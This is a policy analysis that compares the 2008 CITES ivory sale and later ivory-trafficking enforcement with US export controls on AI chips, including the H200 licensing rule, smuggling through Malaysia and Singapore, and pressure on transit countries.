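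Hsiang and Sekar also checked whether smuggling had increased. Because tusks take months to reach a port, they compared seizures up to 2008 with those from 2009 on. African countries had each made an average of 4.8 seizures a year, which rose by about 3.4, or 71 per cent. The average weight seized per country worldwide roughly doubled, from 275 to 587 kg a year. China's count jumped partly because it began including small personal items in 2009. Hsiang and Sekar treat the seizure figures only as supporting evidence.

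Hsiang and Sekar looked for signs that something else had caused the jump. They found no similar jump in the limited records of rhino, tiger and leopard poaching, or in Chinese sales of gold, jewellery or diamonds, which might have risen if investors were fleeing the financial crisis. They also checked sixteen measures of income, trade, aid and Chinese presence in range states. Some showed a statistically significant jump in some versions of the test, but none showed the lasting rise that PIKE did. They concluded that the sale had probably made concealment easier, increased demand, or both, but their data cannot separate the two effects.

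### The dispute over the statistics

The MIKE and ETIS Technical Advisory Group (2016), which advises CITES on its two monitoring systems, told the parties not to use the study. Its main objection was that Hsiang and Sekar gave each site equal weight, so a site with two carcasses counted as much as one with two hundred. CITES's own analysis, which accounts for the number of carcasses, shows poaching rising gradually from 2006 to 2011, apart from a dip in 2009. The group also listed other possible causes around 2008, including the financial crisis, cheaper shipping and the start of the moratorium.

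*To trade or not to trade elephant ivory?*, by Do, Levchenko and Ma, reanalysed the data and found the jump only at small sites. Of the 77 sites, 24 averaged fewer than three carcasses a year, while seven large ones accounted for 51.5 per cent of the poached elephants found. One carcass with a doubtful cause of death can move a tiny site's PIKE from one third to two thirds. The jump lost its statistical significance when the economists changed the recorded cause of death from illegal to legal for seven randomly chosen carcasses at the smallest sites in 2008. Patrols had recently received European money for training, which might have changed how rangers classified deaths.

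Hsiang and Sekar answered the advisory group in *Evidence Should Be Used in Global Management of Endangered Species* (2016). They objected to weighting each year by its carcass count because poaching adds carcasses. If a site has ten natural deaths every year, and poachers kill ten elephants in the first year and thirty in the second, its PIKE rises from 0.50 to 0.75, a plain average of 0.625. Weighting by carcasses gives the second year twice the weight and raises the average to 0.667. They instead gave each site a fixed weight, its average carcass count over the whole period, and found a jump of 0.128, almost identical to the original 0.129. They added that shipping costs fell in 2009, too late to explain a jump in 2008, and that CITES had announced the moratorium in 2007.

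They also accused Do and colleagues of coding and statistical errors, and said it was "extremely rare under any plausible set of assumptions" for misclassified carcasses to create a jump, according to Development Impact's *Weekly links September 30*. Do and colleagues replied with their code and data. An economist then called the original findings "increasingly shaky" in a blog post, *The debate over poached elephants* (2016). Hsiang and Sekar kept their conclusion in a 2019 revision, where they again found a jump of similar size at large and small sites.

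Part of this disagreement is about what to measure. Weighting all sites equally describes the typical site, while giving large sites more weight comes closer to describing the total number of elephants killed. The fixed-weight result answers the advisory group's complaint well, but two other problems remain.

The timing is one reason to doubt that the sale caused the rise. CITES approved China as a buyer in July 2008, but the 66 per cent rise is for the whole year. If poaching was normal until mid-July, it must have run at about 2.4 times the normal rate for the rest of the year. If it had stayed at that rate, PIKE would have been about 0.56 in later years, but it averaged 0.50 from 2008 on. Poachers may have started earlier, on rumours from the March inspection, or something else may have driven the rise. Monthly figures could help to settle this, but CITES's agreements with range states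 prevented it from sharing them with Hsiang and Sekar.

The other problem is that every site was exposed to the same world market in the same year. The 77 sites can show that PIKE rose widely in 2008, but they count as only one event when judging the cause. Prices don't support the case either, since Do and colleagues found no break in 2008 in raw ivory prices in Africa or China. Rising demand and cheaper concealment could have offset each other in the Chinese price, but African poachers would normally need better pay to kill so many more elephants. The price data are thin, at 4,873 records of raw ivory over 46 years, so a modest rise could have gone unnoticed.

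The claim that the sale caused a two-thirds rise in poaching is therefore plausible but unproved. The case for the sale has even less support. Both sides agree that poaching was higher after 2008 than before, and nobody has found evidence that legal ivory displaced illegal ivory, though a displacement of about 3 tonnes a year would have been too small to see in these data.

### The H200 rule of January 2026

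The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. It covers chips below two limits. One is total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles, and the limit is 21,000. An H200 scores about 15,800. The other is the speed at which the chip can read its memory. For chips under both limits that are already on sale in the United States, BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, on these conditions:

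- **American supply:** The exporter certifies that the sale will not delay any order from an American customer or take factory capacity away from chips for American users. The total performance of a given chip shipped to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received since its launch.
- **Independent testing:** A laboratory with its headquarters in the United States and no stake in the deal tests a sample from every shipment before it leaves the country.
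- **Customer checks:** The exporter confirms that the chips are not for military use and describes the buyer's physical security. A buyer must also explain how it screens its own customers, so that a banned organisation can't use the chips remotely.
- **Remote users:** The exporter gives BIS a list of intended cloud customers that are in China, Russia, Iran or five other countries, or that have their headquarters or ultimate parent company there.

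Licence applications are still presumed denied for faster chips such as the B300, for H200s shipped to China from a third country, and for H200s meant for a Chinese company's data centre abroad. A licensed H200 should therefore have been shipped from the United States after a laboratory test. One that arrives in Shenzhen from Malaysia is almost certainly smuggled, whoever bought it.

CITES vetted two countries and then relied on their governments to keep legal ivory separate from illegal ivory. BIS vets each buyer, which should be stricter. But the laboratory only confirms that the chips are no faster than the application claims. None of the nine certifications requires the exporter to list serial numbers, or the buyer to show a year later that it still has the chips. BIS could add either condition to an individual licence.

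### Approvals and deliveries

Licence records published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 19 November 2026 show that the Commerce Department approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million that exporters had asked to send, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for the search company Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). All four are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, though the Pentagon added some approved buyers only after the Commerce Department had cleared their licences.

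If each approved chip counts as one H100-equivalent, the approvals exceed Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled by the end of 2025. But Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent then received about 10,000 each, and a few other companies expected similar shipments, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). The 20,000 chips that ByteDance and Tencent received are about 2 per cent of the number approved. When the committee released its records in November, it was still unclear how many of the approved chips had reached China.

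In 2026, China was approving imports of Nvidia's H200 chips one case at a time, according to James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Companies had to keep most of the chips the US allowed them to buy, understood to be up to 100,000 each, outside the mainland. Most of these had to stay in Hong Kong, which cannot supply enough electricity for them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. A full allowance of 100,000 H200s would draw about 125 megawatts before cooling. China had campaigned for years to join the 2008 ivory sale, but its government was limiting legal chip imports while it built up its own chip industry.

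### Whether legal H200s could hide smuggled ones

Ivory carvers in China needed identity cards because Chinese inspectors could ask for them. Chip dealers in Shenzhen don't need similar paperwork, because China permits the resale of smuggled chips. A legal supply therefore gives smugglers little extra protection inside China, but it makes export violations harder for American investigators to identify. A photograph of H200s in a Chinese data centre was strong evidence of a violation before 2026, but now the owner may have a licence.

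Unused approvals could make this worse. Suppose a company has permission to buy 75,000 H200s but Beijing has let in only 10,000. If the company then buys 20,000 smuggled ones, an investigator who knows only the licensed total would see nothing wrong. The spare allowance would work like the identity cards that ivory dealers kept for their next carving. BIS would detect the smuggled chips if it compared the company's stock with actual deliveries, which appear in export declarations and laboratory certificates.

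Legal sales don't provide cover for smuggled B300s, because BIS has not opened that chip to case-by-case review. A smuggler could try to relabel B300s as H200s and ship them under a licence, but the testing laboratory might find them in its sample. Legal sales therefore mostly help conceal smuggled H200s and slower chips. A Chinese buyer could also resell licensed chips to a military laboratory without involving a smuggler, and BIS can rarely investigate inside China.

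Legal sales should displace smuggled chips more effectively than they displace poached ivory. In the formula, displacement depends on S, which measures how strongly illegal supply responds to price. Smugglers can buy more servers at roughly the market price as long as they can get past the checks, while poachers seem to respond weakly to price. When enforcement limits how many servers get through, as it may have done in late 2026, S is lower and legal sales would cut smugglers' prices more than their volumes. In either case, a company that can buy an H200 openly has little reason to pay a smuggler a premium for one. It may still pay for a smuggled B300, and access to legal H200s may even encourage that by keeping its engineers on Nvidia's software.

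The evidence so far is not enough to test any of this. The price of a smuggled B300 server more than doubled between April and October, while legal H200s were starting to arrive. But the 20,000 legal chips are only about 4 per cent of the roughly half million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's median estimate implies smugglers moved in 2025, so even one-for-one displacement would be hard to detect. The B300 price is also weak evidence about the H200, and there appears to be no published record of smuggled H200 prices or volumes from before and after the August deliveries.

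### Evidence that would separate the two effects

Displacement and concealment both push the smuggled price down, so researchers need to know how many H200s smugglers bring in. ByteDance and Tencent received H200s before other approved buyers, so researchers could check whether those two cut their purchases of smuggled H200s by more than companies still waiting. This would be a better test than a simple comparison with the B300, which would mislead researchers because buyers are moving to newer chips anyway. Hsiang and Sekar could not compare early and late groups, because the ivory announcement reached every poacher at once. The H200 test would still be imperfect, since Beijing chose which companies received chips first.

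Serial numbers would give more direct evidence if BIS had a list of them for every licensed shipment. If a dealer offered an unlisted chip with a copy of a real licence, that would show the licence was being used to hide smuggling. A listed chip held by anyone other than the licensed buyer would show that it had leaked from the legal supply. If unlisted H200s became rarer as deliveries grew, the likelier explanation would be that legal sales were displacing smuggled ones. Most of the approved chips apparently haven't been delivered yet, so BIS could ask exporters for the lists before shipping.

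## Transit hubs

Smuggled chips usually reach China through a third country, because a server bound for Malaysia generally needed no American licence until November 2026. Ivory traffickers also use indirect routes, although CITES bans commercial shipments of African ivory to Malaysia just as it does to China. They do this partly because customs officers in Vietnam are more likely to open a container from Mombasa than one from Singapore.

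### What makes a port a hub

Singapore's port handled about 37 million standard container units in 2019, or roughly 100,000 a day, and most of them only changed ships there. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime and the World Customs Organization estimate that inspectors worldwide check fewer than 2 per cent of containers. If each port checked 2 per cent at random, a shipment that passed through three ports would have about a 6 per cent chance of being seized. Officials seem to stop about 15 per cent of smuggled ivory, so much of their success must come from tips, odd paperwork and other reasons to inspect a particular container.

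Goods in transit also face few legal requirements. CITES exempts specimens in transit from its permit rules as long as they stay under customs control, so nobody in the hub has to approve the shipment. While the container waits, a trafficker can arrange a new bill of lading, the document that names the sender, the receiver and the port of loading. To officers at the next port, the container then appears to come from Malaysia rather than Togo.

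Smugglers can easily form companies to name on those documents. Anyone with a local director can register a company in Singapore online, often within a day, and a smuggler can abandon one that attracts attention and register another. Some hubs handle far more invoices than goods. In its annual report for the year to January 2025, Nvidia attributed 18 per cent of its revenue, about $23 billion, to customers billed in Singapore, but shipments there accounted for less than 2 per cent. Nvidia explained that customers centralise their invoicing in Singapore. This is ordinary business, but it means an investigator can learn very little about a chip's location from the buyer's address.

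Traffickers can use transit hubs with strong rule of law, such as Singapore. It had the fourth-best rule-of-law score of the 55 countries and territories that TRAFFIC compared in CITES's *Report on the Elephant Trade Information System (ETIS)* (2016).

### The ivory routes

TRAFFIC grouped those 55 places by how similar their seizure records were from 2012 to 2014, after correcting for differences in enforcement and reporting. The data included seizures of more than a tonne, and ivory that had passed through a place before officials elsewhere found it. TRAFFIC identified ten "countries of primary concern". China was the main destination. Kenya, Tanzania, Uganda, Togo and Malawi were exit points from Africa, while Malaysia, Singapore, Hong Kong and Vietnam were mainly transit points. The ten featured on the routes of 94 per cent of the large seizures reported since 2009.

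Most of the ivory left East Africa, mainly through Indian Ocean ports such as Mombasa in Kenya. Some went by air, including from Entebbe, the international airport of landlocked Uganda. On the Atlantic coast, Togo's port of Lomé became a leading exporter although the country had almost no elephants. DNA tests later tied large shipments from Mombasa, Entebbe and Lomé to three smuggling networks. In 2012, traffickers sent more than six tonnes from Lomé to Algeciras in Spain, where it changed ships for Malaysia. Customs officers found it at Port Klang, near Kuala Lumpur.

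Malaysia and Singapore had few ivory buyers of their own, so nearly all the ivory that reached them was going somewhere else. Some went through Hong Kong to the Chinese mainland, and some went to Haiphong, a Vietnamese port near Hanoi, and continued overland. Vietnamese officials also seized ivory at Da Nang and Ho Chi Minh City, which are much farther from the Chinese border. These seizures fit other evidence that workshops in Vietnam were carving more ivory.

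Singapore made its largest ivory seizure in July 2019, acting on information from Chinese customs. Officers found 8.8 tonnes of ivory and 11.9 tonnes of pangolin scales in a shipment from the Democratic Republic of the Congo to Vietnam, declared as timber. Chip investigators can't expect similar help from China, because reselling smuggled chips is legal there. Their tips have to come from the United States, suppliers or the hub's own police.

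### Why seizures can rise when smuggling falls

The 2019 seizure added 8.8 tonnes to Singapore's record. In a ranking by weight seized, that would make Singapore look like a worse hub than a port that had let the same container through uninspected.

The number of seizures depends on how many illegal shipments pass through and what share officers catch. Suppose 100 illegal shipments reach a port in one year and officers catch 5. The next year, 80 arrive, but officers have become better at choosing which containers to inspect and catch 12. Seizures have more than doubled even though smuggling has fallen by a fifth.

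ETIS adjusts for this partly through its law enforcement ratio, the share of seizures involving a country that its own officials made. China's ratio for 2012 to 2014 was 0.96, while the average for Malaysia, Singapore, Malawi and Togo was 0.35. Hong Kong's officials more than tripled their seizures compared with the previous three years, and Hong Kong turned up less often in other countries' cases. TRAFFIC took this as a sign of better policing. Malaysia made fewer seizures even though more ivory was heading there.

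The ratio can still make a hub look better than it is. It depends on officials further along the route finding the ivory and working out where it has been, and Vietnam's reported seizures fell over the same period. If Vietnamese officers search fewer containers, Singapore's ratio improves even if nothing changes in Singapore.

The corrections also greatly change the global picture. Officials reported seizing about 10 tonnes in 2007 and 65 tonnes in 2013, more than a sixfold rise, while TRAFFIC's adjusted index of illegal trade roughly tripled. The largest 1 per cent of seizures made up 65 per cent of the total weight, and Malawi entered the top group mainly because of a single seizure.

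### Did traffickers change ports?

Thailand had been a country of primary concern in every ETIS analysis since 2002. In the 2016 analysis it dropped to the second rank, because none of the large shipments seized from 2012 to 2014 was headed there. The Philippines fell further, while Singapore, Togo and Malawi joined the top group over the same years. TRAFFIC suggested that traffickers were "possibly" using Singapore as an alternative to Malaysia, and warned that progress in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda could push the trade towards Malawi or Mozambique.

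The trade did later shift, but not mainly to Malawi. In 2019 Vietnam found about 9 tonnes of ivory at Da Nang, a few months before Singapore's seizure. The shipments had come from the Republic of the Congo and the Democratic Republic of the Congo respectively, across the continent from Mombasa. TRAFFIC put Nigeria in its top group that year.

It is hard to prove that a crackdown in one port caused growth in another. Thailand adopted most of its reforms after early 2013, so they can't explain all of its improvement. Malaysia's traffic grew at the same time as Singapore's, which could mean the whole trade was expanding. The total is better evidence that traffickers moved to other hubs. From 2012 to 2014 the adjusted weight of illegal ivory stayed at about three times its 2007 level, even as Thailand and the Philippines dropped out of the top group. If traffickers had given up when a hub became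 difficult, the total should have fallen, although the margins of error are wide enough to hide a modest decline.

All these ports were subject to the same international ban, so traffickers looked for ones where officials checked less. Chip smugglers could also look for ports with looser rules.

### Chips through Southeast Asia and Taiwan

On 1 October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer in City of Industry, California. He faces three charges, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). Prosecutors allege that in 2023 and 2024 Lui and others bought more than $300 million worth of restricted servers and sent them to China through Malaysia and Singapore. One alleged route ran from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur and then to China. Lui has not been convicted.

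Kovar reports that two Malaysian shipping companies allegedly paid Earthmade more than $176 million between January and October 2024. One order of 27 servers cost about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. At that price, $300 million would buy a little over a thousand servers.

Freight companies normally charge to move goods and don't buy them. BIS tells sellers to be suspicious when a freight company is listed as a product's final destination, and a freight company paying for the product is at least as odd. But prosecutors accuse Earthmade, the seller best placed to notice, of running the scheme. Earthmade's bank could also have seen the payments.

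In 2025 the Justice Department said that two people had used ALX Solutions, another Californian company, to export AI chips to China without licences, beginning in October 2022. According to an affidavit, ALX shipped to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia but was paid by companies in Hong Kong and China. Smugglers can ship goods through many ports, but the final buyer still has to pay someone, so investigators may find the destination faster by tracing payments.

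In the Thai case, the Justice Department alleges that three people began conspiring in May 2023 to send servers to China under the names of Thai companies. That October, one of them ordered 750 servers, 600 of which contained a controlled chip, from a Californian hardware company for about $170 million. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, reports that Indonesian police raided the local subsidiary of Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, at the FBI's request and found unused server racks without the chips. Ang also reports an allegation that Megaspeed funnelled more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with American inspections.

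Taiwan's role comes from the Supermicro and New Jersey cases.

| Place | Part in the American cases, as alleged | Measures by its own government | US licence needed for every non-American buyer since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Stop on the Earthmade, ALX and Tampa routes | Permit for exporting or transhipping US AI chips, from July 2025 | Yes |
| Singapore | Stop on the Earthmade and ALX routes | Fraud prosecution, from February 2025 | Yes |
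| Thailand | Named as the buyers' country; stop on the Tampa route | Promise to scrutinise data centres more closely | Yes |
| Taiwan | Stop on the Supermicro route; false destination in New Jersey | Approval needed for exports to Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, from June 2025 | No |

### What Singapore and Malaysia have done

Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so its police needed an offence under Singaporean law to act. In February 2025 they raided 22 places and arrested nine people. Prosecutors charged three of them with fraud, alleging that they had lied to server suppliers about who would receive the machines. The law minister, K. Shanmugam, said that the servers came from Dell and Supermicro and had gone on to Malaysia. He said investigators did not yet know whether they had stayed there. The transactions came to about $390 million.

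The charge carries up to 20 years in prison, twice the maximum Hsu faced in Houston, and Singapore could bring it without adopting the American rules. But it requires a deceived supplier, so it would not fit a sale in which both sides knew where the servers were going. In the Earthmade case, prosecutors say the seller itself supplied the false papers.

On 14 July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting, transhipping or moving American high-performance AI chips through the country would need a permit and would have to notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. The requirement covers goods in transit, which CITES mostly does not regulate. It also lets inspectors check for violations as chips leave Malaysia. Inspecting servers on arrival achieves little because they may well be going to a Malaysian data centre, whereas a shipment leaving for China without a permit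 breaks the rule.

On 13 November 2026, sixteen months after Malaysia introduced the permit, the ministry said it was checking whether chips brought into the country had been re-exported, and whether this was done legally. Customs and other enforcement agencies would help, according to *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026). Some of those chips may have left before the permit existed. For shipments since July 2025, the ministry could find the answer in its own files if smugglers declared their cargo honestly. But a permit mainly catches people who declare the goods, so Malaysia still needs officers to open outgoing crates labelled as something else.

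### The five-country licence

The American licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, in force since 19 November 2026, covers direct exports, re-exports from elsewhere and transfers within each country. A company in Kuala Lumpur therefore needs a licence to sell its servers to another company in the city. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) justifies the list by citing a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add a country after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The rule also contains a threat to governments that tolerate evasion.

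An Earthmade shipment to a Malaysian buyer would now need an officer's approval first. The rule does much less to stop people who declare servers as adapters, because they do not seek approval.

If the ivory pattern holds, smugglers will try somewhere with fewer checks. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS has also restored its earlier licence requirement for several dozen other countries, including Vietnam and the Gulf states. The most likely alternatives are on neither list but have plenty of lawful server traffic. Taiwan is the obvious one, since smugglers have allegedly used it already. Its factories also assemble many of the world's AI servers, which may be why BIS left it out. Japan is another possibility, since the broker who carried two B300 servers to China in spring 2026 got them there. So is India, where Bloomberg reported in 2024 that a pharmaceutical company had shipped more than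 a thousand high-end Dell servers to Russia.

Chips are harder to reroute than ivory. Lomé could export tusks without any elephants nearby, but a country that suddenly orders thousands of servers needs data centres to run them. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers moved about half a million H100-equivalents in 2025. If these were all H200s, they would draw about 625 megawatts before cooling, more than the entire data centre industry of most countries. Newer chips need less power for the same computing performance, and smugglers can spread their orders over several countries, but BIS could still compare each country's declared imports with its data centre capacity and investigate mismatches.

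BIS would have to act quickly, since $510 million worth of servers in the Supermicro case allegedly went to China in about three weeks. If officials take six months to notice a new hub and add it to the list, a large operation could finish smuggling through it before then.

### The exception for American companies

American cloud companies are building data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in the region. The exception for buyers with an American headquarters or ultimate parent lets them order chips without applying for a licence each time, as long as exporters report the sales. These companies are unlikely to smuggle chips, since they need the chips themselves and would lose a great deal if they diverted them.

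But the category is much wider than those companies. If somebody like the alleged organiser of Earthmade, a Californian company, opened a Malaysian subsidiary, the exporter could send it servers without a licence because its parent would be American. Reselling the servers to a Chinese buyer, or to any local company without an American parent, would be illegal, but BIS would probably learn of the sale only if somebody reported it.

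Exemptions for old or registered ivory invited the same kind of misuse. BIS could prevent misuse of the chip exception by limiting it to named companies that it has already vetted. If BIS wants to keep the exception open to all American firms, it could require each report to include serial numbers and a data centre address, then run timed location checks on a random sample of chips. A real cloud company could comply at little cost, but a subsidiary with only a rented office could not do so for long.

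### The hubs' objections

Singapore's government answered the rule by defending the country as "a trusted international business hub". It said it does not condone companies using their links to Singapore to break other countries' laws, Ang reports. Two ministries said they were studying the details and talking to affected companies and American officials, according to Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026). Thailand's vice-minister for commerce told CNBC that her government was prepared for the rule and did not want the country to become a transhipment hub. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking industry how it would affect investment.

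Malaysia has the most pressing practical complaint, which is that the US rules are unclear. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and the limits on serving third parties, and said he would notify all 117 approved data centre projects once he had an official answer, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). Some of the projects are running and others are under construction. Malaysian industry leaders and economists want clearer guidance and government support for companies that have to adapt, according to The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026). Serene Nah, Asia-Pacific head of the American data centre company Digital Realty, pointed out that the rule is still interim. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

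How much a licence costs a data centre depends on when the owner can apply. At the late November rental price of $7.19 an hour for each B300, a two-month delay costs the owner of an eight-chip server about $83,000 in revenue, or 15 per cent of the server's purchase price. An owner who can apply during construction may lose almost nothing. BIS could remove much of the burden by promising decisions within a fixed period and accepting applications before the servers are ready to ship.

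A stronger objection is that BIS gives no country-by-country evidence for choosing the five, as Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out. BIS also doesn't estimate how much diversion better enforcement of the old rules could have prevented. Brazil is the hardest choice to explain, since none of the American cases described above went through it. BIS may have intelligence it cannot publish.

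CITES gives governments clearer criteria than BIS does. TRAFFIC publishes the variables behind its ranking, so a government can see why it is on the list and how to get off it, as Thailand did. A government that can't tell what BIS wants has less reason to spend money on inspections. BIS could publish similar criteria for chips, such as the share of exported servers that inspectors or location checks have accounted for, and lift the requirement from countries that meet them.

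### Would a worldwide licence be better?

A worldwide licence requirement would leave smugglers no country with looser American rules to route chips through. The January 2025 Diffusion Rule would have come close, but the Trump administration dropped it after protests from industry and American partners. Under the rule, companies in dozens of countries with no record of diversion would have needed permission or an exemption, and a small agency would have had to process the paperwork.

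Requiring an American license for chip exports to every country would not have completely stopped smuggling from shifting between transit hubs. The ivory ban was worldwide, and traffickers still moved between ports as enforcement changed. American licensing would be more uniform, because one agency would decide every application wherever the buyer was, but somebody would still have to check that the servers had arrived and stayed, which is easier in some countries than in others.

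Any workable worldwide system also needs exemptions. The Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer in most countries receive the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without an individual licence. At $25,000 a chip, they would be worth more than $42 million. Ten shell companies could have received 17,000 chips between them unless officials noticed that the same people controlled all ten.

A less burdensome design would require licences for exports of advanced chips to the countries where diversion is most likely, and would require a report with serial numbers and a site address for every other export of these chips. Reports don't delay shipments, and BIS could use them to see when orders from a new country started to climb, then add that country to the licence list. This works only if officials read the reports, and a smuggler's first large shipment through a new hub would probably still succeed.

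Trade statistics provide an independent test of whether smuggling routes are moving. China has been recording far more server imports from Malaysia than Malaysia records as exports to China. If that gap closes in 2027 while a similar one opens with Taiwan, Japan or India, smugglers have probably changed hubs. If it closes and no other gap opens, the licence requirement may have reduced the trade. Hong Kong's figures are also relevant, because goods entering the mainland from there can be recorded under a different trading partner, and China could stop publishing the data.

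## Pressure on governments that tolerate smuggling

A transit country pays for the inspectors who open containers, but most of the harm from smuggling falls on others, so without outside pressure its government has little reason to search carefully. For more than a decade, CITES has pressed governments to act against ivory smuggling by ranking countries, demanding plans from them and threatening their legal wildlife trade. In November 2026 the United States issued a similar threat over chips.

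### How a country enters and leaves the CITES process

TRAFFIC analyses the ETIS seizure records before each CITES conference, roughly every three years. For the 2016 report, it gave a country 1 point for each seizure under 10 kg that involved it, 10 points for each seizure of 10 to 100 kg, and 100 points for each larger one. According to CITES, a country needed 100 points over eight years to enter the analysis, so one seized shipment of more than 100 kg that had passed through it was enough.

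Countries that TRAFFIC ranks as being of "primary concern" may have to write a National Ivory Action Plan, a list of promised actions with deadlines, such as new laws or better port inspections. The CITES Standing Committee, a smaller group of governments that acts between conferences, first asked eight countries for plans in 2013, including China, Thailand, Malaysia and Vietnam. Under the guidelines in force after the 2016 conference, the process ran like this:

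1. TRAFFIC publishes its ranking.
2. A listed government can send the CITES Secretariat information that the ranking left out.
3. The Secretariat recommends whether the country should join the process, and the Standing Committee decides.
4. The country writes its plan, reports on it regularly and rates its own progress on each action, for example as "on track" or "substantially achieved".
5. The country can leave once it has substantially achieved at least 80 per cent of the actions and the rest are on track, if the Secretariat and the committee agree.

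If a government files nothing or makes too little progress, the committee can recommend that all parties suspend commercial trade with it in CITES-listed species. The lists covered about 35,000 species in 2013, from timber trees to crocodiles, according to WWF-Singapore. A suspension over ivory therefore also hurts exporters who have nothing to do with ivory. Those exporters can lobby their own government much more easily than foreign conservationists can.

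Singapore used the second step to fight its 2016 listing. It argued that TRAFFIC had ignored its laws, inspections and prosecutions, and that the Secretariat should not rely on the ranking alone. The committee postponed its decision until late November 2017, almost three years after the period the ranking covered. In the meantime, Secretariat staff and representatives of eight committee members toured Singapore's checkpoints. Singapore also asked TRAFFIC for the code behind the ranking, and said in its second submission that it had not received the code.

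Singapore's request for the code was reasonable, since a government facing sanctions should be able to check the calculation. Its other arguments were weaker. Its port operator said that shippers cannot dictate which ports a container passes through, but a trafficker can choose a shipping line that usually stops in Singapore. Singapore also reported acting on all seven credible wildlife tips it received in 2017. Only one concerned ivory, and it led officers to six small ornaments. Less than two years later, on a tip from China, officers found the 8.8-tonne shipment.

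Ang reports that Singapore also answered the American listing in November 2026 by pointing to its strong rule of law. But in TRAFFIC's 2016 analysis of ivory, rule-of-law scores did not help explain how good countries were at making seizures.

### Thailand's ivory shops

Thai law allowed people to sell ivory from domesticated elephants, and dealers used it to sell African ivory as Thai. In February 2013 WWF and TRAFFIC urged CITES governments to begin the procedure for suspending trade with Thailand, Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The next month Thailand's prime minister, Yingluck Shinawatra, opened the CITES conference in Bangkok by promising to end the ivory trade, but she gave no date.

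In July 2014 the Standing Committee judged Thailand's progress inadequate and told it to pass the necessary laws by the end of March 2015 or face a suspension. Thailand brought African elephants under its wildlife protection law, and its Elephant Ivory Act took effect in January 2015. Owners had until 21 April to register their ivory. TRAFFIC's surveyors counted the ivory on open sale in Bangkok throughout this period.

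| Survey of Bangkok shops | Ivory items on display | Stage of the pressure |
|---|---|---|
| January 2013 | 5,865 | Before the prime minister's promise |
| May 2014 | 14,512 | After the promise, before the deadline |
| June 2016 | 283 | After the new laws |

The number of items more than doubled after the promise, then fell by 98 per cent once laws and a threat with a deadline backed it. Thailand later left the action plan process.

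A suspension would have been expensive for Thailand, a large exporter of orchids, because CITES regulates trade in every orchid species. But the Thai army seized power in May 2014, and the legislature it appointed could pass bills with little opposition, so the coup may have mattered as much as the deadline. The surveyors also counted only what shops displayed. Dealers could have moved stock online or under the counter, although buyers who never see a product are less likely to ask for it.

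Thailand's ivory registration repeated a risk from 1986, because officials had few ways to check where the ivory came from. About 44,000 people registered some 220 tonnes, more than the UN's estimate of two years of worldwide illegal supply.

### Rhino horn, tiger bone and American sanctions

The United States can also act alone to punish a country. Under the Pelly Amendment, a 1971 law that Congress extended to wildlife in 1978, the government can certify that a country's citizens are undermining a treaty that protects endangered species. The president may then restrict imports from that country.

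In September 1993 the Interior Secretary, Bruce Babbitt, certified China and Taiwan over their trade in rhino horn and tiger parts used in traditional medicine. President Clinton gave both until March 1994 to improve. That April he announced a ban on wildlife products from Taiwan but spared China because he judged it had made more progress.

China had made its largest change before the certification. In May 1993, several months after American conservation groups had petitioned for sanctions, it banned domestic trade in rhino horn and tiger bone and removed both from its official list of medicines. Taiwan had restricted the trade but enforced the rules poorly. After the sanctions began, it rewrote its wildlife law in October 1994 to impose much heavier penalties and set up a specialist enforcement unit. Clinton lifted the import ban in mid-1995.

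The Taiwanese goods that the United States banned were worth only about $20 million a year, less than a thousandth of what Taiwan sold there. Taiwan's government presumably feared a wider ban and bad publicity more than the lost sales. Taiwan could not join CITES, because most countries do not recognise it as a state. A government that depends heavily enough on the country applying pressure can therefore give way over a treaty it never signed.

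The Chinese ban was less secure. In October 2018 China announced that it would again allow some medical use of horn and bone from farmed animals, but after protests abroad it postponed the change within weeks.

### Plans that changed little

In March 2015 the CITES Secretariat told parties to suspend wildlife trade with Laos, Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which had failed to deliver the required ivory paperwork. Laos did produce a plan, but in late 2016 Lucy Vigne and Esmond Martin, working for the charity Save the Elephants, counted more than 13,000 ivory items in 81 shops there. They called the market the fastest growing in the world, with about ten times as many items as a few years earlier. Most buyers were Chinese visitors, who could no longer buy ivory as easily in Thailand.

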